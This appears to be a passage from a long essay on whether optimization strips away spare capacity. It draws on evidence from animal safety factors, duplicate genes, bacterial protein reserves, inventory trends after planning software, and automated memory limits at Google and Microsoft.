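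Chance also affects which genes spread, which biologists call genetic drift. Suppose a mutation removes a useful buffer and so reduces its carriers' offspring by 0.1 percent. By the standard formula, in a population of 100 cells it takes over about 90 percent as often as a mutation with no effect. In a population of 10,000 it almost never takes over. Selection is therefore a weaker optimizer in small populations, which can lose buffers that larger ones would keep.

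### Spare capacity in bones and intestines

Organs such as the heart can do far more than ordinary life requires. The physician Samuel Meltzer pointed this out in a 1906 lecture, disputing the belief of some physiologists at the time that living bodies could have no excess capacity because nature wastes nothing. In *Safety factors as a ‘design’ principle of animal form and function*, Hicks and Wang trace the idea from Meltzer to R. McNeill Alexander, who applied it to biomechanics in the early 1980s, and Jared Diamond, who extended it to physiology in 1991.

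A safety factor is capacity divided by load. For a bone, it is the force that would break the bone divided by the largest force it has to withstand. For an intestine, it is the fastest rate at which the intestine can absorb a nutrient divided by the normal rate. A safety factor of 2 therefore means more spare capacity in a bone than in an intestine, because the bone's figure already allows for the heaviest expected use.

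According to *Estimating three-dimensional outflow and pressure gradients within the human eye*, the biologist Andrew Biewener found safety factors of 2 to 4 against bone fracture. The factor was about 2 for a hopping rat, a jumping dog, a jumping horse and a charging elephant. Engineers who use a single safety factor commonly choose one in the 2 to 4 range.

An invented example shows how selection could produce such a number. The largest load in an animal's life averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20. Bone strength has a standard deviation of 15 percent across individuals, and both are normally distributed. A break kills the animal before it breeds. Heavier bones take more food to grow and carry, so each additional point of safety factor reduces the number of offspring by 2 percent.

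| Average safety factor | Chance of a fatal break | Extra cost of bone, compared with 1.5 | Total loss of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 percent | 0 | 4.8 percent |
| 2 | 0.3 percent | 1 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 3 | 0.002 percent | 3 percent | 3.0 percent |

The best safety factor is close to 2. If loads varied twice as much, it would rise to about 2.4. Real animals show some sign of this relationship. Birds and mammals place more predictable loads on their hind legs than many other land vertebrates do, which may allow lower safety factors in their leg bones.

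In tendons that work as springs during running, a larger safety margin interferes with storing energy. Under a given force, a tendon with twice the cross-sectional area stretches half as far and stores half as much energy. Alexander found remarkably low safety factors in these tendons, whereas *Biomechanical consequences of scaling* reports high ones in most other tendons.

The main competing hypothesis is symmorphosis, which C. Richard Taylor and Ewald Weibel proposed in 1981. It holds that animals build and maintain only as much structure as they need. Comparisons between species support it for the blood, heart, muscle capillaries and mitochondria, which together carry oxygen to the muscles and use it there. They contradict it for the lung, the part of the pathway in contact with the outside air. But "need" in these tests means demand at the limit of performance. An animal whose heart exactly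 matches that demand still has much unused capacity at rest, so symmorphosis allows more spare capacity than it seems to.

Measured safety factors in living things typically range from 1.2 to 10, and it is often unclear why a particular organ has the value it does. Lactating mice consume four times as much of the sugar maltose as virgin females (Lam, O'Connor and Diamond, 2002, *Loads, capacities and safety factors of maltase and the glucose transporter SGLT1*). The intestine can grow in response to a lasting increase like this, so it doesn't have to maintain the full capacity all the time. Its reserve mainly has to cover the period before new tissue is ready.

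Some capacity may look spare because biologists have not counted everything it handles. Five-day-old rat pups could digest and absorb 8 to 13 times as much lactose, the sugar in milk, as they consumed. *Ontogeny of intestinal safety factors* (1999) suggests that milk may contain other substances that the same enzyme has to digest. If so, reducing the enzyme to match the lactose alone would remove capacity already in use.

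### Genes with a backup

Duplicate genes are harder to explain than thick bones. If two identical genes can each do a job, losing one does no immediate harm, and mutations will eventually disable one of them. In 1997, Martin Nowak and colleagues modeled ways for both copies to persist, and *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes* (Krakauer and Nowak, 1999) surveys several such models.

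Much depends on how often the backup has work to do. In a simplified version, the main gene fails in a fraction *f* of individuals, who die unless they have a working backup. The backup then raises its carriers' average survival by about *f*. Mutation disables the backup itself at a rate *u* per generation, and carrying it costs a fraction *c* of offspring. In a large sexual population, selection can maintain the backup only if

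*f* > *c* + *u*.

If mutation is the only threat and damages each gene in one individual in 100,000, the main gene's failure rate, *f*, is no larger than the backup's mutation rate, *u*, and selection cannot maintain the backup. The backup may persist if the main gene mutates more often. It is much less likely to be lost if developmental errors disable an intact main gene in, for example, one individual in 1,000, because *f* is then 100 times as large as *u*. A backup may also have a function of its own, and selection for that function preserves it even if the main gene never fails.

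Selection may still slow the loss of a backup that it cannot keep forever. In *Redundant Gene Functions and Natural Selection*, Wagner (1997) argues that selection slows this loss substantially even in small populations, because when individuals have redundant genes, fewer of their offspring suffer from harmful mutations.

*Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast* reports that pairs of duplicate genes often still compensate for each other's loss after about 100 million years of evolution. A quarter of the pairs tested shared at least one essential function. *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports redundancy that has lasted more than 80 million years in a small worm, though only 11 percent of the duplicate pairs tested had a detectable shared function. Genes not under selection would probably have decayed long before, so selection must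 have kept acting on these pairs.

Spare capacity can look more useless in the laboratory than it is. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* describes a collection of yeast strains, released by a group of laboratories in 2002, that each lack exactly one gene. With plenty of food, about 80 percent of the deletions had no obvious effect. Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues then grew the strains under hundreds of chemical and environmental stresses, and in 2008 they reported that 97 percent of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. Most of the genes that seemed dispensable in comfortable surroundings therefore mattered in other conditions.

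However, a gene that helps yeast survive an unusual drug in the laboratory may seldom help it in nature. The experiment shows that the genes can matter, but selection keeps them only if wild yeast needs them often enough.

Exposure to one kind of disturbance can also preserve protection against another. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* finds that deleting a gene tends to have related effects on a cell's resistance to mutations, environmental changes and random variation. Selection rarely favours resistance to mutations directly, because any particular mutation is rare. Environmental changes are common, so selection for coping with them may produce resistance to mutations as a side effect. Similarly, the firebreaks that owners in the divided forest built against their neighbours' fires also protected them from a change in the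 lightning.

### Spare copies and unlike parts

Biologists distinguish redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job, from what Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally call degeneracy, in which different parts can do it. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat with two engines to one with sails and oars. Bad fuel could stop both engines but wouldn't affect the sails or oars. Andreas Wagner's term "distributed robustness" means much the same as degeneracy.

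Parts that differ from the ones they back up can also avoid the problem that duplicate genes face. If such a part has a regular job of its own, selection maintains it for that job, even if it is needed as a backup only once in a thousand generations. A warehouse has a similar margin if the vans that deliver to its customers can also fetch supplies when a truck breaks down. The warehouse couldn't cut this margin without giving up the deliveries.

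Simulations in *Networked buffering* compared systems of identical spares with systems of partly overlapping parts. The overlapping systems coped better with mutations when parts could cover for one another in a chain. If part A failed, part B could take over its work, part C could take over some of B's, and so on until the shortage reached a part with spare capacity. The advantage disappeared when only parts directly related to the lost function could respond. A planner that removes spare capacity far from a critical machine may therefore still leave that machine less protected.

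### Unused protein in bacteria

The burden of slack is easier to see in bacteria, because biologists can measure their growth directly. Making surplus protein slows a fast-growing cell, yet *Escherichia coli*, the common gut bacterium, makes more of many proteins than seems best for steady growth. *Quantifying the benefit of a proteome reserve in fluctuating environments* (Mori, Schink and colleagues, 2017) considers whether starving cells keep the surplus as a reserve for when food returns. For repeated cycles of famine and feast, the paper derives how large a reserve of ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, produces the most growth during a feast of a given length.

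Whether spare enzymes help a strain depends on how often its food changes. In an invented example, a lean strain doubles every 60 minutes but needs two hours to resume growing after each change, while a strain with spare enzymes doubles every 63 minutes and resumes after half an hour. If the food changes every 10 hours, the second strain ends each period with about twice as many descendants as the lean strain from the same starting number. If it changes every 32 hours they tie, and if it changes every 100 hours the lean strain ends with about nine times as many. Like the idle press, the spare enzymes have option value, although selection can favour them without any calculation.

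Experimental results are consistent with this. When *E. coli* loses its supply of amino acids, the building blocks of protein, it has to make its own. *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* describes cells that grow slowly on rich food but already contain more of the enzymes needed to make amino acids, and they resume growth much sooner. *Quantification and Classification of E. coli Proteome Utilization and Unused Protein Costs* sorts the cell's proteins by whether they contribute to current growth, prepare for other nutrients or protect against stress. Faster-growing cells devote less of their protein to preparation and protection, so these reserves vary with conditions.

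*Protein overabundance is driven by growth robustness* offers a different explanation, which applies even when the food supply is constant. It attributes most surplus protein to random differences between cells. If a cell needs at least 5 copies of a protein and copy numbers vary only by chance, a cell that makes 5 on average will fall short 44 percent of the time, but one that makes 15 on average will fall short less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the cell needs 5,000 copies, an average surplus of only 5 percent gives even better protection. The theory therefore predicts large relative surpluses for rare proteins and small ones for common proteins, and the study finds that pattern.

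The model also does not rule out a reserve for changes in food, especially among proteins involved in metabolism. A constant environment could help separate the two explanations. Reserves for other foods should shrink there, while a surplus that protects against random variation should remain, because every new cell still faces that variation.

Animal cells also have this kind of spare capacity. *Protein Stability Buffers the Cost of Translation Attenuation following eIF2α Phosphorylation* cites evidence that only about 20 percent of proteasomes, the machines that break down unwanted protein, are busy in unstressed cells. Each proteasome is large and takes a lot of resources to make, which suggests that the idle ones have some use, but the low percentage alone doesn't show what that use is.

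### Bacteria on a constant diet

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment has kept separate populations of *E. coli* for more than 50,000 generations with glucose as their only source of carbon and energy. The ability to use other foods no longer affects how many offspring a cell leaves, so it is a margin that selection does not protect.

Many of these abilities declined, and biologists have disagreed about the cause. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, explains that selection itself may favour changes that improve growth on glucose but damage growth on other foods. Alternatively, mutations may gradually break functions that no longer matter, because selection has stopped maintaining them.

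Selection and decay should leave different traces when a function is lost. If selection favors losing the function, separate populations should lose it early and in similar ways. If useless functions decay through mutation, populations with high mutation rates should lose more of them. Mutations that don't affect fitness accumulate at the rate they arise, regardless of population size. If the chance of a mutation disabling a given unused gene is one in 10 million per generation, an ordinary population would have about a 0.5 percent chance of losing that gene within 50,000 generations, and a population that mutates 100 times as fast would have a 39 percent chance.

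*The problem of mediocre generalists* compares the two main tests. After 20,000 generations, Cooper and Lenski found that losses had come soon after the populations adapted to glucose and that populations with high mutation rates had not lost more than the others, which pointed to selection. After 50,000 generations, Leiby and Marx measured growth differently and on a wider range of foods (*Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, 2014). By then, the populations with high mutation rates had lost more, and Leiby and Marx concluded that decay was the main cause. They also found that growth on some other foods had improved.

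Both results can be right if selection caused many of the early losses and decay caused more of the later ones. In the early losses, progress on the objective damages a function that the objective omits. This fits claim (b), in which optimization power and an omission together cause harm. Decay also requires an omission, but it needs no optimization power. For example, if a company keeps a standby generator in its warehouse but never services it, the generator may not start after ten years.

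Constant conditions can also create new weaknesses. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* found that several of Lenski's populations came to need citrate, another ingredient of their medium, to grow best on glucose. The citrate helps them obtain iron, and because it was always present, selection never penalized relying on it.

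An unrewarded function can survive if a rewarded one depends on it. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* studied self-copying computer programs that could perform several logical operations but earned rewards for only one, EQU. The descendants of two ancestors lost most of their other operations but always kept OR, because it contributed to their score on EQU. They often got better at OR as they got better at EQU.

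### Bacteria inside insects

The most extreme gene losses have occurred in bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells. *Buchnera*, which lives in aphids, has one of the smallest known genomes. *Tempo and mode of early gene loss in endosymbiotic bacteria from insects* explains that its ancestors had larger genomes and that its free-living relatives include *E. coli*. The aphid provides steady food and shelter, so *Buchnera* no longer needs many of the genes for coping with change.

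Mendonça, Alves and Pereira-Leal (2011), in *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution*, tested whether genomes in predictable surroundings lose redundancy in particular. They found that reduced genomes had lost duplicate genes but kept a variety of protein families, and they attributed this to selection based on simulations. Different species had kept different families, so history also affected which genes survived. The result fits the idea that, in predictable surroundings, backup copies are less valuable to a cell than the range of things it can do.

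Genomes can shrink without selection for efficiency. When insects pass bacteria to their offspring, only a few cells reach each one, so chance strongly influences which genes survive. These bacteria can also rarely replace a damaged gene with a working copy from another cell. Harmful mutations can therefore build up step by step, a process known as Muller's ratchet. Bacterial mutations delete DNA more often than they add it, so a gene that has stopped working eventually disappears. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* calls Muller's ratchet one of the most prominent and widely accepted explanations for genome reduction but considers the mechanisms far from established.

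Selection for economy may contribute to gene loss, since a smaller cell needs less energy and food. *Random Genetic Drift and Selective Pressures Shaping the Blattabacterium Genome* weighs selection against genetic drift as explanations for the shrunken genome of a bacterium that lives in cockroaches, and contrasts it with *Prochlorococcus*, a free-living ocean bacterium whose genome has also shrunk. *Prochlorococcus* has enormous populations in which chance has little influence, so drift is a poor explanation for its losses. Both bacteria have lost genes for repairing DNA, and one can't tell from a genome's size alone which process reduced it.

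The insect bacteria count against claim (a), that power alone produces fragility. Some have probably lost useful genes that acted as buffers because selection was too weak to keep them. A stronger optimizer with the same objective would have kept more of those genes, although it might have removed more of the genes that brought no benefit.

### How often a buffer has to be tested

Evidence from bones, genes and bacteria broadly supports the idea that spare capacity persists where varying conditions repeatedly make it useful. But those conditions must recur before the spare capacity is lost, because selection cannot preserve it on the basis of future need.

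In a hypothetical population of one million cells, half have a buffer that reduces their number of offspring by 1 percent in each generation. Occasionally, a shock kills every cell without the buffer. If the first shock comes after 1,000 generations, about 40 cells with the buffer are left, and they can rebuild the population. Without a shock, the last of them would disappear after about 1,400 generations, so a first shock after 2,000 generations would kill the entire population.

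A planner that knew about the shock could keep the buffer through all 2,000 generations. Selection acts only on what happens in each generation, so its objective is a proxy for long-term survival that omits future disasters. A buffer that reduced fitness by only 0.1 percent would last about ten times as long, which may help explain why small reserves survive long quiet periods better than large ones.

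Populations that died out left no descendants for biologists to study. Living species all come from lineages that still had the buffers they needed when shocks came, sometimes by luck, so they probably make natural selection seem better at preserving buffers than it is.

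## Did planning software reduce inventories?

Companies report their inventories in their accounts, so researchers can check what happened to this kind of slack as planning improved. Many large firms bought planning software from the 1990s on. *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2007) reports that more than 75 percent of the global Fortune 1000 were using SAP's system by 2002. If better planning strips buffers, these firms' inventories should show some reduction.

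### What the software calculates

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software keeps one set of records for a whole company, from sales and materials to accounting and staff. When a salesperson enters an order, for example, the software can immediately change the production plan and generate purchase orders to suppliers (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, 2002).

The basic planning step is arithmetic. Suppose a factory has to build 40 pumps in week 8, and each pump needs two seals, for a total of 80. It has 30 seals in stock and 20 on order, so it is 30 short. If seals take three weeks to arrive, the software proposes ordering 30 in week 5. If a manager has entered a safety stock of 10 seals, it proposes 40. The software treats the safety stock as a constraint, so this step doesn't remove any buffer that someone has specified.

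Vendors sell more advanced planning tools as supply chain management (SCM) software. These tools forecast demand and optimize order quantities and the movement of goods. Some calculate safety stock, often with the formula based on forecast error and lead time. Aral and colleagues list smaller batches, shorter lead times and lower stocks among the expected benefits. Sharing forecasts with suppliers can also weaken the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customers' demand cause growing swings in orders further up the supply chain.

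### Only part of a stock is a buffer

The pump-parts warehouse held 300 spare pallets plus a batch that shrank from 500 pallets to zero over the five days between deliveries, averaging 250. If software makes it cheap to order every day, each delivery falls to 100 pallets and the batch averages 50. Average total stock then drops 36 percent, from 550 pallets to 350, even though all 300 spare pallets remain.

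Batch stock gives some accidental protection. If the supplier's plant burns down at a random moment and nothing more arrives, the warehouse can keep shipping for an average of 5.5 days with the old deliveries and 3.5 days with the new.

Work in process is stock that a factory has started on but not finished. A plant that starts 100 pumps a day and takes ten days to build each one has 1,000 pumps in process. If the build time falls to four days, the plant has 400. Customers can't use half-built pumps, but parts waiting between two machines can keep one machine running while the other is under repair.

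Company accounts divide stock into materials, work in process and finished goods, but any of the three can include both batches and buffers. When stocks of finished goods fall, the accounts don't show whether the company is making smaller batches or holding less in reserve.

### The long-run record

*Have U.S. Manufacturing Inventories Really Decreased?* (Rajagopalan and Malhotra, 2001) used Census Bureau data on 20 manufacturing sectors. *What Actually Happened to the Inventories of American Companies* (Chen, Frank and Wu, 2005) studied publicly traded manufacturers and found that the median firm held enough stock for 96 days in 1981 and 81 days in 2000.

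| Type of stock | 20 sectors, 1961–1994 | Publicly traded manufacturers, 1981–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Fell in most sectors | – |
| Work in process | Fell in most sectors | Fell by about 6 percent a year |
| Finished goods | No significant trend in more than half | Did not fall |

A decline of 6 percent a year compounds to about 70 percent over 19 years. Work in process earns nothing while it waits, and much of it was probably waste. Finished goods fill customers' orders, and a company that runs out of them loses sales. The pattern would make sense if firms kept the stock they would lose money without, but the accounts don't show whether this was the reason.

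Some finished goods may have moved to other companies. MHL News, a trade publication, describes data from the researchers Ginter and LaLonde showing that finished goods rose significantly in half the industries, despite efforts to reduce them. Companies that supplied retailers seemed to be holding more than ever, while retailers kept their own finished goods steady and reduced all their other inventory. Ginter and LaLonde suggest that this happened because the balance of power between retailers and their suppliers changed. A powerful retailer can insist on quick deliveries and let its suppliers pay for the spare stock needed to make them. The retailer then reports less inventory, but the supply chain as a whole may have as much slack as before.

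The timing also makes it hard to credit software with the whole decline, much of which came before ERP systems were common. Rajagopalan and Malhotra checked whether stocks fell faster after 1980, when many firms began trying hard to reduce them. Stocks of materials and work in process did fall faster in about half the sectors, but in manufacturing as a whole, none of the three types of stock did.

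Stocks also fell in wholesale and retail. *US Retail and wholesale inventory performance from 1981 to 2004* (2007) reports that the median wholesaler's stock fell from 73 days to 49. Retailers' stocks began to decline only around 1995. That timing fits the spread of planning software better, but much else in retailing was changing then.

Chen, Frank and Wu also compared firms' inventories with their share prices. Firms with abnormally high inventories had abnormally poor long-term returns, and firms with slightly below-average inventories had good ones. Firms with the lowest inventories had only ordinary returns. One would expect this if firms cut waste first and then useful buffers. But low inventory can also be a symptom of trouble, for instance when a firm can't afford materials, so the returns don't prove that the leanest firms had cut too far.

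### Stocks since 2020

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Business* series divides the stock that manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers hold at the end of a month by that month's sales. The ratio was 1.41 in October 2024, according to CME Group, and 1.38 a year later. The Census Bureau put it at 1.28 in May 2026, or about 39 days of sales, down from about 43 in October 2024.

The bureau's *Manufacturing and Trade Inventories and Sales* (2026) shows that the ratio of inventories to sales fell from 1.38 to 1.32 in the year to March 2026, even though the value of inventories rose by 2 percent. Sales must therefore have grown faster than inventories, by 6 to 7 percent. These figures are not adjusted for price changes, so inflation may account for some of the fall. If a shop raises its prices but still values its stock at what it paid months ago, its ratio falls even though it holds the same goods.

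A second official measure barely moved over the same months. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) put the ratio of nonfarm business inventories to final sales at 2.12 in the second quarter of 2025 and at 2.08 in both the third quarter of that year and the second quarter of 2026. The recent figures are therefore weak evidence that American businesses are running down their buffers.

Retailers' stocks were low for part of the pandemic. The retail inventory-to-sales ratio reached 1.24 in August 2022, its highest since February 2021, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Business Inventories Continue to Rise*. In April 2026 it was 1.26. Strong demand and late deliveries can empty shelves whatever the plan was, so low stocks in 2021 don't show that planners had chosen to hold less. A later rise could mean either that shops were rebuilding their buffers or that goods weren't selling.

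### Firms that bought the software

National figures mix firms that use planning software with firms that don't. Hitt and colleagues separated the two groups using SAP's records of the ERP licences it sold in the United States from 1986 to 1998. They compared stock turnover, the cost of the goods a firm sells in a year divided by the value of its stock. Adopters' turnover was about 8 percent higher than non-adopters', after allowing for industry and year. Among adopters, turnover was about 16 percent higher during installation than before, and remained above its old level afterwards.

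However, well-run firms might both manage stock tightly and be more likely to buy software. Aral and colleagues tested for this by separating the purchase of a system from the day it goes live, which often comes more than a year later. If good performance led firms to buy, inventory turnover should already be high at purchase. Their preliminary draft covers 698 American customers of one vendor from 1998 to 2005. Turnover was no different at purchase but about 14 percent higher once ERP was running. For a firm with 81 days of stock, that would mean a drop to roughly 70 days.

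When Aral and colleagues analysed the different systems together, SCM software was associated with a further gain of about 12 percent in turnover and with higher profits relative to assets and equity. ERP on its own brought no measurable gain in profit. But firms can install SCM only after ERP, and Aral and colleagues think the firms that succeed with ERP are the ones that go on to buy SCM. Some of the apparent benefit of SCM may therefore be due to its buyers already being more successful.

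*The financial performance effects of IT-based supply chain management systems* (Dehning, Richardson and Zmud, 2007) compared the performance of 123 manufacturers in the year before they adopted SCM systems with each of the two years after, adjusting for the median change in each firm's industry. The firms adopted the systems between 1994 and 2000. Inventory turnover, gross margin, market share and return on sales all improved, according to the University of Arkansas' *Reducing Expenses, Increasing Profits*. The effects were strong in purchasing and distribution but small in manufacturing and assembly. Work in process, which is the inventory held in manufacturing and assembly, showed the largest long-run decline, so such software probably doesn't explain much of that decline.

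Other comparisons measured financial results instead of inventories. Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) studied 186 announcements of ERP systems and 140 of SCM systems. They found that ERP adopters had some improvement in profitability but none in share returns, while SCM adopters improved on both. *ERP Systems Implementation And Firm Performance* compared ERP adopters with a matched group of firms and also found that adopters did better after adoption.

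In all these studies, the software's effects are hard to separate from those of the changes that came with it. Hitt and colleagues suggest that some early gains came from "belt-tightening" before the system was complete, such as a new inventory policy or fewer suppliers. Dropping a supplier can remove a buffer that never appeared in the accounts as stock. Hitt and colleagues also mention reduced flexibility as one possible reason some of the financial gains faded after installation.

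Turnover also doesn't measure whether customers received their orders on time. Aral and colleagues cite one study of deliveries, published by Andrew McAfee in 2002. At one high-tech manufacturer, lead times and on-time delivery got worse just after the firm adopted ERP, then improved significantly after several months. This suggests that planning software can improve service in ordinary conditions, but a study of one manufacturer can't show how often it does, or whether firms that cut their stock kept up the same service.

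### Policies that learn from past sales

Newer software can learn when and how much to order directly from data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out ordering policies in a simulation and adjusts them to get a higher score. At Amazon, Madeka and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator built from historical data and reported better results than standard methods, both in simulations and in real use. Because a policy can raise its score either by holding less stock or by losing fewer sales, its effect on buffers depends on how much the score penalizes running out of stock.

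Suppose a shop earns $10 on every unit it sells and loses $1 on every unit left over at the end of the week. It profits most by holding enough stock to meet demand in 10/(10 + 1), or 91 percent, of weeks. If demand varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 100 units, this requires a buffer of about 134 units. If each customer who finds the shelf empty also takes $20 of future profit to another shop, the shop should meet demand in 30/31, or 97 percent, of weeks, which requires a buffer of about 185 units.

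A policy scored only on this week's profit would therefore hold 51 units too few. Better training would bring it closer to 134 units, not 185. The shop's reported profit could rise for months before anyone noticed the missing customers.

A simulator that replays past sales also assigns no value to stock that would cover a shock missing from the records, such as a port closure. A company could test whether a learned policy removes waste or buffers by randomly assigning similar products to the old and new policies and comparing their stocks at the same rate of filled orders. But the trial would have to run through a serious disruption to show what the remaining stock was worth.

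### Large shocks

There is little evidence on whether users of planning software fared worse in large shocks. The adoption studies by Hitt, Aral, Dehning and their colleagues use data that end in 2005 or earlier, so they miss both the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. They also measure average performance, which can improve even if losses in rare bad years grow.

Planning software could plausibly help or hurt a firm in a shock. A firm that has cut its stock from 81 days to 70 runs out 11 days sooner when supplies stop. If the software also helps the firm notice the problem and find another supplier 11 days sooner, the firm is no worse off. McCarthy and Zakrajsek, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that American industries had corrected inventory imbalances faster since the mid-1980s, which helped shield production from swings in sales. But they studied whole industries and did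 not compare firms that adopted the software with those that didn't, and the years from 1983 to 2000 were unusually stable.

Installing the software can also cause a shock. Hitt and colleagues mention the chocolate maker Hershey, which missed its expected earnings by 10 percent and partly blamed a late installation. FoxMeyer, a $7 billion company, claimed in court that its SAP system contributed to its bankruptcy. A company that can't process its orders may fail even with a full warehouse, so such cases are weak evidence of whether the software removed useful stock.

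A better test would compare firms with stronger and weaker planning tools by how many orders they left unfilled during the pandemic. Researchers would need to match the firms by industry, size and type of product, but not by how much stock they held just before the pandemic. If the software does harm by reducing stock, comparing only firms with equal stock would hide that harm.

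## Did automated scheduling reduce spare capacity?

Data centres can fill some gaps in the inventory record, because their operators measure both spare capacity and failures every few minutes. At Google, a program runs as a "job" made up of many copies, called tasks, spread over different machines. Each task has a memory limit, and Google's system may kill a task that exceeds it. Engineers therefore tend to request far more memory than their jobs need. The difference between the limit and actual use is called slack.

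Google built software called Autopilot to set these limits automatically. Its main goal is to reduce slack while keeping the risk of killed tasks low. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) report in *Autopilot* that slack averaged 23 percent of the limit in jobs managed by Autopilot, compared with 46 percent in those managed by people. About a tenth as many jobs were severely hit by memory failures under Autopilot. For a job that uses 100 gigabytes (GB) at busy times, 46 percent slack means a limit of about 185 GB, and 23 percent means about 130 GB.

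### How Autopilot sets a limit

The simpler of Autopilot's two main methods records each task's peak memory use in every five-minute window and halves each window's weight every 48 hours. A peak from a week ago counts about 9 percent as much as one from today, and one from 30 days ago about 1/33,000 as much. For most large jobs, the method sets the memory limit near the top of this weighted record and adds a safety margin of 10 to 15 percent.

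The second method uses machine learning. It tests every possible limit against past use and picks the one with the lowest total of

*w*ₒ × (windows above the limit) + *w*ᵤ × (windows below the limit),

plus a charge for changing the limit. Here *w*ₒ is the weight on running over and *w*ᵤ is the weight on leaving memory unused. Autopilot runs many versions of this calculation, which differ in how quickly they forget the past and how much safety margin they add. It then uses the version that would have done best for that job so far.

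Suppose a task's memory use peaked at 4 GB in 60 windows, 5 GB in 39 and 8 GB in one, and that the weight on unused memory is 1.

| Limit | Cost if running over has a weight of 10 | Cost if running over has a weight of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 400 | 2,000 |
| 5 GB | 70 | 110 |
| 8 GB | 99 | 99 |

Autopilot chooses 5 GB with the lower weight, which leaves the rare peak uncovered, and 8 GB with the higher weight. Google's engineers tune the weights, which roughly reflect the value of lost business and the cost of machines. No weight would make the formula cover a 12 GB peak that has never happened, though the safety margin might cover part of it.

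### Less slack and fewer failures

Google already charged its engineers for the memory they reserved, so they had a reason to lower their limits. They seldom did, because the work was tedious and setting a limit too low could do much more harm than setting it too high. People changed limits only 334 times in a month across 10,000 jobs with manual limits. Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times as often per job. More optimization power removed slack that people had left despite the charge, which is what we would expect if optimizers consume slack.

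Failures became rarer here, although the claim also predicts more fragility. Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs for a month. With a "hard" limit, the system kills a task as soon as it exceeds the limit. With a "soft" limit, the system kills the task only if the machine is running short of memory. A severe day is one on which a job lost at least five tasks or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was more.

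| How the limit was set | Average slack | Killed tasks per task per day | Severe days, all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60 percent | 0.069 | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46 percent | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, simpler method | 31 percent | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23 percent | 0.013 | 98 |

Much of the slack in manual limits was evidently waste, since jobs with far less slack failed less often. Autopilot also reacts faster than people do, and a quick response can replace spare capacity. In one case, a fault made a job with a manual limit use more and more memory. Its tasks started to fail at about 17:30, and the engineer on call didn't raise the limit until 19:30. Rzadca and colleagues think Autopilot would probably have raised it in time.

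However, some of the risk moved elsewhere. A task's limit can rise only if its machine has room, and the system may make room by ending less important tasks. The machine-learning method also kills tasks about six times as often as the simpler one. Its designers accept this because most jobs can lose a few tasks without much harm, but that holds only if owners run enough extra tasks. Autopilot's ability to cut the slack in memory limits therefore depends partly on those extra tasks.

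### Were the jobs comparable?

The jobs in the four groups differed in more than how their limits were set. Small jobs use Autopilot by default, and some jobs may have manual limits because Autopilot handled them badly. Rzadca and colleagues suspect that engineers choose soft limits for jobs whose memory use is especially erratic. The reduction is tenfold when Autopilot is compared with these jobs with manual soft limits, and about eightfold when it is compared with jobs with hard limits. Autopilot also gives all its jobs soft limits, which may prevent some failures whatever the limit is.

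A second comparison avoids some of these problems by following 500 jobs that moved to Autopilot in the same month. Their average slack fell from 75 percent in the month before the move to 20 percent in the month after. The memory they reserved but did not use fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. The number of days on which a job lost at least one task fell from 348 to 48. Almost all these jobs had hard limits before the move, so the switch to soft limits could explain part of the improvement in reliability. The sample also leaves out jobs that failed to migrate, although Rzadca and colleagues say there were few.

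The drop in slack is too large to be explained by these differences alone, and reliability in ordinary months probably improved. But a few months of data are weak evidence about reliability during rare shocks. Rzadca and colleagues ran randomized trials only on small groups of jobs, because moving large, important jobs requires their owners' consent.

### Promising the same capacity twice

Google also promises its jobs more capacity than it has, expecting that they won't all use their full limits at once. In *Borg*, Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) compared a month of records from May 2011 with one from May 2019. By 2019, the limits added up to well over the machines' capacity for both processors and memory. In 2011, Google had been more cautious with memory than with processors, because a shortage of processor time only slows tasks down, while a shortage of memory kills them.

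The typical machine was busier in 2019 and had less idle capacity, but fewer machines were using more than 80 percent of their processor capacity because the newer system spread work more evenly. When the system had to remove tasks, 97 percent of the jobs affected were less important ones. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the most important jobs lost a task this way.

Cloud companies can do the same with paying customers, who rent virtual machines, shares of a server that behave like separate computers. If one customer needs 16 GB by day and 8 GB at night, and another needs the reverse, reserving each customer's peak takes 32 GB. Guaranteeing each 8 GB and letting them share another 8 GB takes 24 GB. Microsoft's Coach system looks for customers with such complementary patterns. In simulations, it could fit up to about 26 percent more virtual machines on the same servers (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues,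 2025, *Coach*). The paper's detailed results suggest a larger gain, since a simpler method added 22 percent and Coach added another 16 percent on top of that.

In simulations of Coach, memory shortages occurred less than 1 percent of the time. A more aggressive version added 9 percent more capacity but raised the shortage rate by 2 percentage points. Reidys and colleagues also created shortages on a real server by running a video-conferencing program that needed more memory than Coach had predicted. Programs on neighbouring virtual machines ran up to 4.3 times slower. When Coach predicted the shortage and acted early, the slowdown was at most 1.3 times.

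In the first shortage, Coach freed memory that no program had used recently. In the second, there wasn't enough of that memory, so Coach had to add unallocated memory from the same server or move a virtual machine to another one. Adding memory and moving a machine both require spare capacity that Coach has not already committed.

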